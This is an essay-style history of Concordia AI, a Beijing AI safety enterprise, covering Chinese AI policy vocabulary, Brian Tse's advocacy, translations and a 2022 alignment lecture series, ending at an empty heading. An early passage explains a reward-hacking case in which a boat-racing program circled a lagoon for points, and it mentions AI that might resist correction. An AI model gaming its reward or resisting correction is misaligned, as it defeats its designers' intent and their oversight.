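# Concordia AI's founding and early work between China and the West, 2020 to 2023

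## AI safety in China before Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI, or Anyuan AI, in Chinese) is a small social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse, a former investment banker, founded it in 2020, and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a contributor profile from a Singapore government conference, lists him as its chief executive. Concordia AI drew attention in 2023 largely because of the timing of its report on AI safety in China. It released the report on 23 October, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. Nine days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most capable AI models, with China among the guests. Chinese views on those risks were still poorly understood abroad, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

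### The basic terms

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether because people misuse them or because their makers can no longer control them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is difficult because the designers have to turn the goal into something a machine can measure.

OpenAI, the American AI company, described a simple case in 2016. Its researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. They rewarded the program for points, assuming that scoring well would also mean winning. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored higher than human players did but never finished the race. The program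 had worked as trained, but the researchers had rewarded points when they wanted it to win.

A boat in a game hurts nobody, but the stakes are higher with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. An AGI with a badly chosen goal might pursue it in ways people could not foresee or stop, so some researchers consider AGI an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many of their colleagues disagree. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) describes scientists and engineers as split over whether such a threat is likely and how soon it might come, and says some policy specialists see the subject as a distraction from harms AI already causes.

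In the 2010s most people working on AI safety lived in Britain and the United States. Many came to it through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded and staffed much of this work. Its supporters also spent heavily on field-building, meaning the courses, events, translations, grants and jobs that create a research community.

### One word for safety and security

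Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". For years senior Chinese leaders have repeated the formula 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, which can be translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or with "secure" in place of "safe". An alignment researcher who reads "safe" will probably take the formula as a promise to keep AI systems from escaping human control. "Secure" suggests protection against hackers and against dependence on foreign technology. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safe/secure" where the context leaves the meaning open. In this case he thinks the leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind rather than the technical safety of the systems.

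DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the Chinese government's main AI plan translates the Chinese word *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure". The opening part refers to AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", while later passages use "secure and controllable".

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), separates safety from security using a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this rule, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian because its sensors are poor has a safety problem. A car whose software an intruder can rewrite has a security problem, which could lead to the same accident.

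Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, shows how the shared word can hide such a link. Suppose a carmaker argues that its vehicle has a countermeasure for every dangerous situation it has identified. An attacker could bypass the check on remote software updates and change the threshold at which the car notices an obstacle, a security breach that would invalidate the safety argument. But if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may go through the list of dangerous situations and never ask who might attack the car. Zhao thinks Chinese researchers know the difference but lack an easy, consistent way to write it down, so he proposes another word, *anbao* (安保), for security. He was still making that case in May 2026, so the vocabulary had not settled by then.

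The breadth of *anquan* in official use is easiest to see in a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the white paper renders the word as "security" almost throughout. Its drafters sorted the risks of AI into six classes:

- cybersecurity, such as flaws and back doors in the software on which AI runs
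- data, including leaks, tampering and biased training data
- algorithms, including models whose decisions nobody can explain
- information, meaning the content that AI helps to spread
- society, above all unemployment
- national security, both military and political

The drafters also counted uses of AI *for* security as part of the subject, including censorship and monitoring public opinion. They knew something of the Western debate and cited the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for beneficial AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had backed in 2017. They also recommended bringing AI closer to human values and avoiding an arms race, but loss of control over an advanced system is not one of their six classes.

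China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more critical of this official vocabulary. It argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On the white paper's evidence, this is a fair criticism of officials, who treated controlling information as part of *anquan*, but it describes scientists much less well because their concerns varied.

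### Plans, principles and institutions, 2017 to 2020

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan to more than 1 trillion between 2020 and 2030.

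Only a small part of the plan deals with risk. These passages, in DigiChina's translation, mention changes in employment, damage to privacy, and problems for law and international relations. A section on *anquan* supervision calls for studies of AI's effect on national security and state secrets, an early-warning system, and oversight of algorithms from design to use. It gives priority to jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. One clause elsewhere lists "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, which may refer to machines turning against their makers' purposes. The government wanted to have the first AI laws and some capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025.

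Chinese companies and local governments already had AI plans of their own, and the central government was in some ways following them, according to Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford. He was speaking in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), where he disputed the Western view of the plan as a central command and the beginning of Chinese AI policy. Ding's own rough index put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's. Chinese strategists also thought they were behind, partly because the Obama administration had published three papers on AI in 2016. This belief gave officials a standing reason to put growth ahead of caution. Policy advisers still quote a party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", in which the word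 for security is again *anquan*.

Two documents from 2019 went further on distant risks. On 25 May, a group of research bodies released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), the signatories included the country's two most famous universities. The English version of the clause on controlling risks calls for "security" of data, "safety and security" of the AI system, and "safety" of the environment around it, which is close to the distinction Zhao would draw seven years later. Another clause encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). On 17 June, the science ministry's expert committee published its own governance principles. The eighth, in DigiChina's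 *Translation* (2019), commits the field to continued research on the future risks of increasingly advanced AI.

The long-term concern had thus appeared in documents with respected backers before Concordia AI existed, but it carried little weight. The Beijing principles were a non-binding initiative, and only one of their fifteen clauses dealt with AGI. The committee's text is no more specific. The same committee did not adopt firmer wording, that AI should always remain under human control, until a document of September 2021. Sheehan treats this as the first hint of frontier AI safety in Chinese policy.

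The same few institutions recur throughout Concordia AI's early history:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research centre that led the release of the Beijing principles and hosts a prominent annual conference.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national research academy; Zeng works at its Institute of Automation.
- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is China's foremost university for science and engineering, and the home of Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.
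- Peking University endorsed the Beijing principles, and one of its deans, Gao Wen, has lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI.
- The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, was its chair.

Professors have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and Sheehan finds that Chinese company executives are much less vocal than American ones. Anyone who hoped to put a new risk on China's policy agenda would have to start with academics like Yao, Xue and Zeng.

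### Two research communities

When Chinese computer scientists talked about safe AI in those years, they mostly meant robustness, interpretability or security. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile, such as a stop sign that someone has put a sticker on. Interpretability is the study of how a model reaches its outputs. Security covers attacks, data theft and, in China, forbidden content.

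The evidence for this pattern is mostly retrospective, and some of it comes from Concordia AI. In its summary of its 2023 report, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, the organisation described Chinese AI safety standards as oriented mostly towards security and robustness. Sixth Tone, which drew on the same report and interviewed outside researchers, wrote in January 2024 that Chinese safety research dealt mainly with existing models rather than more advanced future ones. Both accounts were written after interest in AGI surged, so this emphasis was probably stronger in 2019. In America and Europe too, discrimination, privacy and jobs dominated the discussion, and the people who worried about losing control of AI were a minority.

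Research on robustness usually assumes that the goal is right and that the system may fail to reach it, whereas those who fear a loss of control assume a very capable system that reaches a goal nobody wanted and perhaps resists correction. Making the CoastRunners program more robust would only have made it circle its lagoon more reliably. Interpretability is useful for both concerns, because a researcher who can see inside a model might notice a bad goal before the model acts on it. Ding told Sixth Tone that security measures could also help. He thought regulators might one day use China's register of algorithms, which dates from March 2022, to govern AGI. But Chinese had fewer terms for discussing loss of control. As late as January 2026, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reported that the Chinese literature had no established definition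 of AI "loss of control".

A small group of Chinese scientists also worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues date this concern to the late 2010s or earlier, and Sheehan says it began to appear in public around 2020. But few people were active both in this group and among the safety researchers in Oxford or San Francisco.

Language was one obstacle, since few Western safety researchers could read Chinese papers, though Chinese scientists routinely read English ones. Many Westerners also assumed that there was no Chinese work on the subject to read. Ding listed as a myth the belief that China had no discussion of AI safety or ethics, and he pointed to a book from the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, that called for more awareness of AI safety. His interview with Wiblin and Harris took place at an effective altruism conference in London, where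 experts on Chinese AI were still fairly unusual.

In China, though, training, funding and career prospects discouraged work on AI safety. Zeng told China Daily in June 2019 that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social effects of their work. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies interpretability, told Sixth Tone that by his estimate he spent less than 30 per cent of his research time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding. He also doubted that the work would help his career. He said this more than a year after ChatGPT had made the subject fashionable, so a young researcher in 2019 would have had even less reason to choose it.

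Trust was harder to gain than language skills. Ding, who was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa, found that people in China shared information with him more readily because they saw him as partly an insider. He also found that they were less forgiving of his mistakes in Mandarin than of those made by classmates who looked more American.

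## How and why Concordia AI was founded

Brian Tse was better placed than most people to get past these obstacles. He speaks three Chinese languages and has studied at the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua and Harvard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet of biographies from a conference that January. By then he had worked at J.P. Morgan as an investment banker and at a Chinese AI hardware start-up.

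His biographies give no exact dates for these jobs, though SCAI puts the banking before his move into AI safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tse said he had started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua and the hardware company. This was around the time AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The match excited him, but he was more interested in how to govern such technology, and that interest led him to Britain.

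Tse was a policy affiliate at Oxford by January 2019. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, lists him under the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk, while the booklet lists him under the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both are right, because GovAI was then part of the institute. GovAI is now a separate non-profit, and Tse was still an affiliate there in December 2023.

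Tse was also an effective altruist, and by early 2019 he was leading the movement's community in the Chinese-speaking world. He had advised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of effective altruist causes, on grants worth millions of dollars. He had also written the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of how it would develop AGI.

By his own account, he consulted for OpenAI around 2019, when the company was deciding how to release GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would misuse. He was also at the time a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an alliance of technology companies and non-profits. He then returned to Beijing and worked with BAAI on what he called one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions. He did not name the set, but the Beijing principles of May 2019 fit the description.

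### A career guide for effective altruists

Tse publicly argued for work between China and the West before he had an organisation to do it. In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Todd and Tse (2018) urged effective altruists to become China specialists. 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd co-founded, published the guide, and *EA Newsletter March 6, 2018* (2018) shared the recommendation with the wider movement. 80,000 Hours has since revised the text, but the current version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, still dates China's 2017 AI plan to "last summer", so much of the original probably survives.

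The argument began with China's importance to nearly every problem effective altruists cared about, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. China probably ranked third in AI, after the United States and Britain, and Britain was a contender only because DeepMind was based in London. Yet few people in the movement knew much about China, and Western organisations that wanted advice on the country struggled to find anyone who understood both China and effective altruism.

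Todd and Tse therefore thought that knowledge was scarcer than money. Their rough target was at least ten people who had each spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China, with perhaps four of them working on AI. These specialists could do research, work in government on policy towards China, or advise Western groups on how to deal with Chinese counterparts. The guide was also open to Chinese citizens, preferably those already involved in effective altruism in the West. The expertise was mainly intended for Western organisations.

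The guide's warning against "outreach" is more surprising, given Tse's role in the movement. A bad first impression would be hard to undo, and being blacklisted by the Chinese government would set an organisation back almost permanently. Translation had already gone wrong. The first Chinese term for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could pass for the name of a political ideology. One possible term for existential risk, 生存危机, differed by only one character from the title of a computer game. People with a deep understanding of China would have to write the materials for a Chinese version of effective altruism from scratch. In the meantime, the guide recommended making a few strong connections with Chinese experts.

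The current version states that no Chinese organisation works explicitly on long-term AI safety. That line must be left over from an earlier version, since Tse later founded such an organisation.

At an effective altruism conference in London in 2018, Tse gave a fuller reason for starting with experts. He argued that conflict between great powers raises the risk of other catastrophes, much as tobacco raises the risk of many diseases. Countries competing over advanced AI, for instance, might give up safety research to save time. He doubted that the United Nations could respond quickly enough, and he expected private firms to matter more in AI than they had in nuclear weapons. He preferred agreements between companies or laboratories, and meetings where researchers from different countries would settle on common principles.

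### OpenAI's worry and Xi Jinping's slogan

In the talk *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, Tse (2019) presented this argument to people building and studying AI. He gave it on 5 January 2019 at an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk. His slides call the event the Asilomar conference, after the Californian venue of the previous meeting. The audience was mostly Western and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and staff from OpenAI and DeepMind. Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and several people from Tencent also attended.

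Tse took his starting point from the OpenAI Charter. Its drafters feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and he showed their sentence in English and in his own Chinese translation. He then offered three premises as a basis for coordination, each with Chinese evidence:

- **AGI is a serious possibility in the coming decades.** Tse cited a survey of AI experts in which the median Chinese forecast was 28 years. Huang had guessed 15 to 30 years, and a Tencent vice-president had named AGI as one of the company's AI laboratory's three strategic directions.
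- **AGI brings significant uncertainty and risk.** Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, had written that serious scientists should not touch "strong AI", because its arrival might be humanity's greatest crisis of survival. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had warned of an irreversible end to humanity, or at least to its history.
- **International cooperation on AI can benefit everyone.** For this Tse quoted President Xi Jinping and Liu He, then a vice-premier.

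The evidence for each premise is good, but it comes from different people. Academics gave the warnings about extinction. Xi had spoken of cooperation on law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and Liu had described technology as a double-edged sword. Neither mentioned AGI in the passages Tse chose, so the slides do not show that China's leaders shared OpenAI's fear of a race.

Tse's title brought the two together. In Chinese it ends with 人类命运共同体, usually translated as "community of shared future for mankind", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* later described as an important foreign policy slogan of Xi's. The slogan is a general call for countries to see their fates as linked, and it doesn't specify which dangers they share. Tse named AGI as one. A Western researcher could take his proposal as a way to avoid a race, while a Chinese official could take it as existing foreign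 policy applied to a new technology. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Baidu, also used the slogan in May 2023 when he called for countries to cooperate so that people would not lose control of advanced AI.

Tse had more trouble with the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". He listed "AI safety vs AI security" among the short-term challenges, and his own slides are inconsistent, with *anquan* as "safe" in one of Li's principles and "secure" in a speech by the scientist Tan Tieniu. He also quoted the 2018 white paper from the industry ministry's think tank, with *anquan* as "security/safety". The quoted passage recommends international research on robustness, bias and models that nobody can explain, which was a fair basis for joint technical work, though not for work on loss of control.

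Tse proposed four forms of cooperation. Laboratories could do safety research together, building on partnerships such as Huawei's with the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese companies could join international alliances, as Baidu had just done with the Partnership on AI. Machine-learning researchers could form an international community, and those who had written ethical principles in different countries could look for common ground between them. He asked his listeners to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, contact with researchers and technical workshops. He also suggested a "Track II" dialogue on AGI safety between China and the United States, in which experts would talk without representing their governments.

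### Cooperation between rivals

Later in 2019 Tse spoke again at EA Global, the effective altruists' conference series. US-China relations had worsened, so he began by arguing that countries can compete and cooperate at the same time. He borrowed the phrase "cooperative rivalry" from the political scientist Joseph Nye. He then described three kinds of AI risk that he thought both sides had reason to reduce.

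His example of an accident was the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped set off a sudden fall of about a trillion dollars in the American stock market and the shock spread abroad. He suggested that researchers could meet at safety workshops and test their systems on common benchmarks, while standards bodies worked on reliability. On misuse, he discussed GPT-2. If one laboratory holds back a dangerous model and another publishes something similar, holding back achieves little, so he wanted Chinese and foreign laboratories to discuss common norms for publication. He took encouragement from FIRST, an international body with American and Chinese members that shares information about computer security incidents.

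His third risk was the race itself. Tse pointed to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He said the engineers had switched off the emergency brakes because a car that kept stopping would look bad beside competitors' cars. He feared that countries competing with much more powerful systems would make the same trade-off, and he called this "the Bostrom Trap", after Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Leaders in Washington and Beijing already talked about the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Tse hoped that they and the heads of technology companies would also recognise an AI race as a shared danger.

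Tse's most ambitious remedy again drew on the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to AGI first, if that project cared about safety and had compatible values. Tse suggested that other leading laboratories adopt the same policy. Between an American and a Chinese laboratory, such a promise would depend on each trusting the other's values and ties to the state. Tse acknowledged that he had left out industrial espionage, the links between China's civilian and military technology, and civil liberties, which he thought deserved a separate discussion. This part of his plan is incomplete without them, because they are the most likely grounds on which an American laboratory would refuse to help a Chinese one.

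When someone asked whether any progress was possible without the Communist Party's agreement, Tse objected to the assumption that government involvement must be bad. He said a safety conference at Tsinghua with official support would still be a good place for researchers to work together. He also thought China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capabilities. He said Chinese companies typically had one research scientist for every two engineers, the reverse of the ratio at Google Brain or Facebook's AI laboratory, because they focused more on products and near-term profit. He was thinking five to twenty years ahead, when he expected more powerful AI to give both countries a stronger reason to cooperate.

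In this talk, Tse described the Beijing principles as China's most significant contribution to avoiding an AI race. If these were the principles he had worked on with BAAI, he was praising a text he had helped develop. He also said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the Asilomar Principles had influenced Chinese thinkers, which is relevant to how far the ideas he brought to Beijing were already Chinese.

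### From Concordia Consulting to Concordia AI

In the 2025 interview, Tse said he founded the organisation around the time of his work with BAAI, to connect the different worlds he had worked in. He gave no year, but his account fits the founding date of 2020.

Concordia AI first went by the English name "Concordia Consulting". GovAI's profile of Tse uses that name in describing him as founder and chief executive, and adds that he was advising several AI book authors about publishing in China. Staff also used "Concordia" alone, as one research analyst did in a 2022 reply to jskatt under *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a question on an effective altruism forum. The organisation's newsletter, launched in 2023, has used "Concordia AI" since its first issue. Outsiders took a little longer to adopt the new name, and the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in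 China* still credits the October 2023 report to Concordia Consulting.

*Concordia* is Latin for harmony or agreement. Concordia AI gives its Chinese name, 安远AI, in the newsletter without explaining it. The first character, *an*, means peace or safety and begins the word *anquan* (safety or security). The second, *yuan*, means far or distant. Together they could refer to safety and the long term, which would suit the organisation's work, but Tse may have had something else in mind.

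Concordia AI's legal form is less clear than its usual description suggests. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, the second edition of the organisation's report, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) call it a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance, but they do not name the certifying body or explain how the organisation is registered. The Bush China Foundation's profile of Tse calls it a start-up.

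Little is on record about the first employees. The analyst who wrote on the forum was already giving talks on Chinese AI safety in February 2022, so Tse had at least one colleague by then. The analyst described Concordia's aim as the safe and responsible development of AI, with a particular focus on China. Three other people can be named, though their starting dates are unclear:

- Kwan Yee Ng was senior programme manager by May 2024. She has a background in international relations and degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast about the report.
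- Jason Zhou is the first-named author of the 2024 report.
- Julia Chen grew up in Britain and spent six years in Beijing, where she worked for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and for Amazon's cloud business as well as for Concordia AI.

Ng and Chen, like Tse, had experience of both China and the West, the combination Tse and Todd had asked for in 2018. It is unclear how many people worked at Concordia AI in 2023. Zhou and colleagues thank a wider team and a network of affiliates but give no headcount.

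### Income

In the first issue of its newsletter, in 2023, Concordia AI described itself as independent and said that it was not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. Zhou and colleagues repeated this in the "Conflicts of interest" section of a 2024 report, where they also disclosed that the organisation had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They said that none of this business was related to the report.

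This disclosure is more than many small organisations publish, but it rests on Concordia AI's word and gives no client names, amounts or dates. It does not show whether the fees covered most of the budget or very little, or whether any company whose safety work the report assesses was also a client. The stated policy rules out money from governments and political groups but allows money from companies. Zhou and colleagues do not mention grants from foundations or gifts from individuals. Tse's earlier work advising Open Philanthropy on its grants is not evidence that Open Philanthropy funded Concordia AI.

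## Translations and the first alignment lecture series

Some of Concordia AI's first known work was translation. Benjamin Todd, Tse's co-author on the 2018 career guide, had urged effective altruists not to rush it. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) warned that a bad first impression could last, a danger he called "lock in". For example, many English readers still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning money to give away, though its staff had repeatedly said otherwise.

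In Todd's plan, a movement would first find about a hundred committed people who spoke the language, test written material on them, and only later publish, preferably books and podcasts. A Chinese introduction written from scratch might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern around 400 BC, where an English one would quote the philosopher Peter Singer.

One commenter replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity. The commenter said that small groups needed something to read, and that anyone worried about distortion should prefer a faithful translation to a new text by newcomers. Another commenter, who had seen the movement grow in Germany and Switzerland, agreed with Todd. They said that German readers had the introductory books but little of the advanced material, and that journalists kept asking about charitable donations.

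Writing on AI avoids some of these problems. In the 2022 forum discussion that Concordia AI's research analyst joined, jskatt pointed out that a reader can see why advanced AI might be dangerous without first accepting effective altruism. jskatt wanted translators to start with course material on alignment and thought this might also be less risky than translating general texts about the movement. The works Concordia AI is known to have translated were also about alignment.

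### *Human Compatible* in Chinese

The best-documented example of a Western safety text reaching Chinese readers is *Human Compatible*, a book for a general audience that Stuart Russell published in English in October 2019. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, so Chinese computer scientists could hardly dismiss him as an outsider.

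Russell criticises the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. OpenAI's boat-racing program is a small example of how this goes wrong. In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, a review of his Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell (2020) summarises his alternative in three principles. The machine's only objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer; it is uncertain what they prefer; and it learns about their preferences from how they behave. Such a machine should let people switch it off, because it would treat their decision as evidence that it had misjudged what they wanted. This protection can fail if the machine becomes wrongly certain about their preferences.

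Russell wanted Chinese researchers to develop this approach and policymakers to avoid an arms race. He had good contacts of his own. In 2020 his centre invited 24 Chinese participants to its workshop. That June he spoke on a panel with Xue Lan, chair of the science ministry's AI governance committee, and met at length with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

CITIC Press, a large Chinese publisher, published the Chinese edition in autumn 2020. At least one person at Russell's centre worked on it. To sell a foreign book in China, a local publisher usually buys the rights and hires a translator, so it has to expect enough sales to cover the cost.

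The Chinese edition's main title, AI新生 (roughly "AI reborn" or "AI's new life"), is more optimistic than Russell's and drops both the idea of compatibility with humans and the "problem of control" in his subtitle. CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists a 2021 Japanese edition with the same title, and Turkish and Ukrainian editions that kept the control problem on the cover.

Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, the head and chairperson of the Beijing research centre BAAI, then endorsed the book. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Huang, who is also a professor at Peking University, among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at a conference. Concordia AI's analyst, who described all this in a February 2022 talk, called the conference one of China's most prestigious but did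 not name it. It was most likely BAAI's own annual conference in Beijing.

The analyst dated the endorsements to 2021, some months after the book's publication. They may have been part of later publicity, unless the analyst's date is wrong by a year.

By September 2020, Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, had called the book a "fascinating masterpiece". He thought Russell's proposal had opened a new direction for research. Yao held a public dialogue with Russell at the BAAI conference on 10 June 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

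These names would have reassured a student or an official who had never heard of Russell, but they are weaker evidence that the translation changed anyone's mind. Huang had attended the Puerto Rico conference on AGI in January 2019, well before the Chinese edition, and Yao's praise also came before it. With the translation, scientists who already took the problem seriously had something in Chinese to recommend.

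It is hard to say how many people read it. For comparison, the Berggruen China Center, a research centre at Peking University, reported that a book of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers, also from CITIC, sold more than 6,300 copies in its first year. Similar sales would be respectable for a serious book, but far below the number of people working in Chinese AI.

It is unclear whether Concordia AI had any part in the Chinese edition. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, by gpcn, credits a growing group of people, working on China and on what effective altruists call global priorities, with helping to support the translation. Tse was part of that wider community, and his company advised authors of AI books on publishing in China. He was also linked to the endorsers' institution, BAAI. Synced (2021), an AI news site, introduced him as coordinator of a BAAI network on AI and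 sustainable development. But gpcn does not mention Concordia AI. The company's analyst discussed the book at length and mentioned translations that Concordia AI had made, but did not claim that it had a role in this one. The most likely reading is that people close to Tse helped while CITIC and Russell's centre did the main work.

### Who translated what

Several other safety texts were available in Chinese by 2022, most of them with no known connection to Concordia AI. Vael Gates, who had compiled reading for AI researchers, listed *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on the future of AI; *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk; and the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest. One reader found that links to the newsletter's Chinese version now led to the English site, and Xiaohu Zhu replied that he had updated the Chinese version.

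| Text | Chinese version | Who was responsible | Concordia AI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | By January 2019 | Brian Tse | None; it did not yet exist |
| *Human Compatible* | Autumn 2020 | CITIC Press | Unconfirmed |
| *The Precipice* | By 2022 | Book translation, with support from the group gpcn describes | Unconfirmed |
| *Life 3.0* | By 2022 | Book translation | None known |
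| *Alignment Newsletter* | By 2022 | Xiaohu Zhu kept it up to date | None known |
| Several works on alignment | By about August 2022 | Concordia AI | Translated them to publicise its lectures |
| "AI Alignment Review" | Between October 2022 and November 2024 | Zhonghao He, a Concordia AI affiliate | A project in He's work for it |

Only the last two rows are clearly Concordia AI's own work, and both are poorly documented. The analyst wrote that staff had translated "a bunch of AI alignment works" but did not name the works. The review appears among past projects in the CV of He (2024), who joined as a remote affiliate in October 2022.

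Tse also co-edited a Chinese book, *Global Perspective on AI Governance* (全球视野下的人工智能治理), published by Tongji University Press. SCAI included it in his profile in December 2023 but did not describe it as a translation or a Concordia AI project.

Funders were becoming more interested in paying for translation by then. The Future Fund, an effective altruist funder, had picked a translation proposal as one of the winners of a competition for project ideas, though jskatt complained that the proposal focused on general effective altruist texts. On 23 August 2022, Eli Rose advertised for bilingual people to help Open Philanthropy translate web pages on AI safety and related subjects. Neither the award nor the advertisement is evidence that Concordia AI received money for its translations.

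### The lecture series

Concordia AI used its translations to advertise what its analyst called the "first ever lecture series on AI alignment in China". The analyst wrote that it had recently finished, in reply to a question that jskatt had posted on 4 August 2022, so it probably ended around the middle of that year. The speakers included:

- Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who founded the *Alignment Newsletter*
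- Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute
- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge
- Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback
- Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on the field
- Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley

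Concordia AI itself claims that the series was the first. The claim is plausible, because Chinese safety researchers mostly worked on other subjects and Russell's appearances in China were single events. The analyst gave no lecture titles, host or audience figures, and without knowing the audience's size, nobody can judge how much the series achieved.

All six speakers worked in Britain or the United States, and they included some of the best-known people in alignment. A student who attended every lecture would have heard the subject as the speakers defined it. The analyst had told the February audience that many Chinese safety researchers did not study how to specify a machine's goals. If Concordia AI wanted experienced lecturers on that subject, it would have found most of them abroad.

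It did have some Chinese candidates. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, another senior scientist who advised the government on AI, published an article with colleagues on the risks of AGI and possible responses. The article summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors include Christiano and Steinhardt. Leading Chinese scientists were therefore already citing work by half of the named lecturers.

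Huang or Gao could have explained to students why the subject mattered in China, which would have made it harder to accuse Concordia AI of only repeating Western ideas. The analyst wrote that the series "included" these six, so it may also have had a Chinese speaker whom the analyst did not mention.

Microsoft Research Asia's *Societal AI* describes a lecture series on "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" that began a few months later, in November 2022. It opened differently, with a talk by Wan Xiaohong, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, on how to decide whether people are accountable for their actions. The series' subject was broader than alignment, and a Chinese scholar could introduce it from his own research.

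Two of Concordia AI's lecturers, Tegmark and Krueger, later spoke in person in Beijing. They discussed the risks of AI at a Tsinghua event on 8 June 2023, hosted by Zhang Ya-Qin, head of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). ChatGPT had made the subject popular by then, so the invitation may have had little to do with the earlier lectures.

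### Choosing the Chinese words

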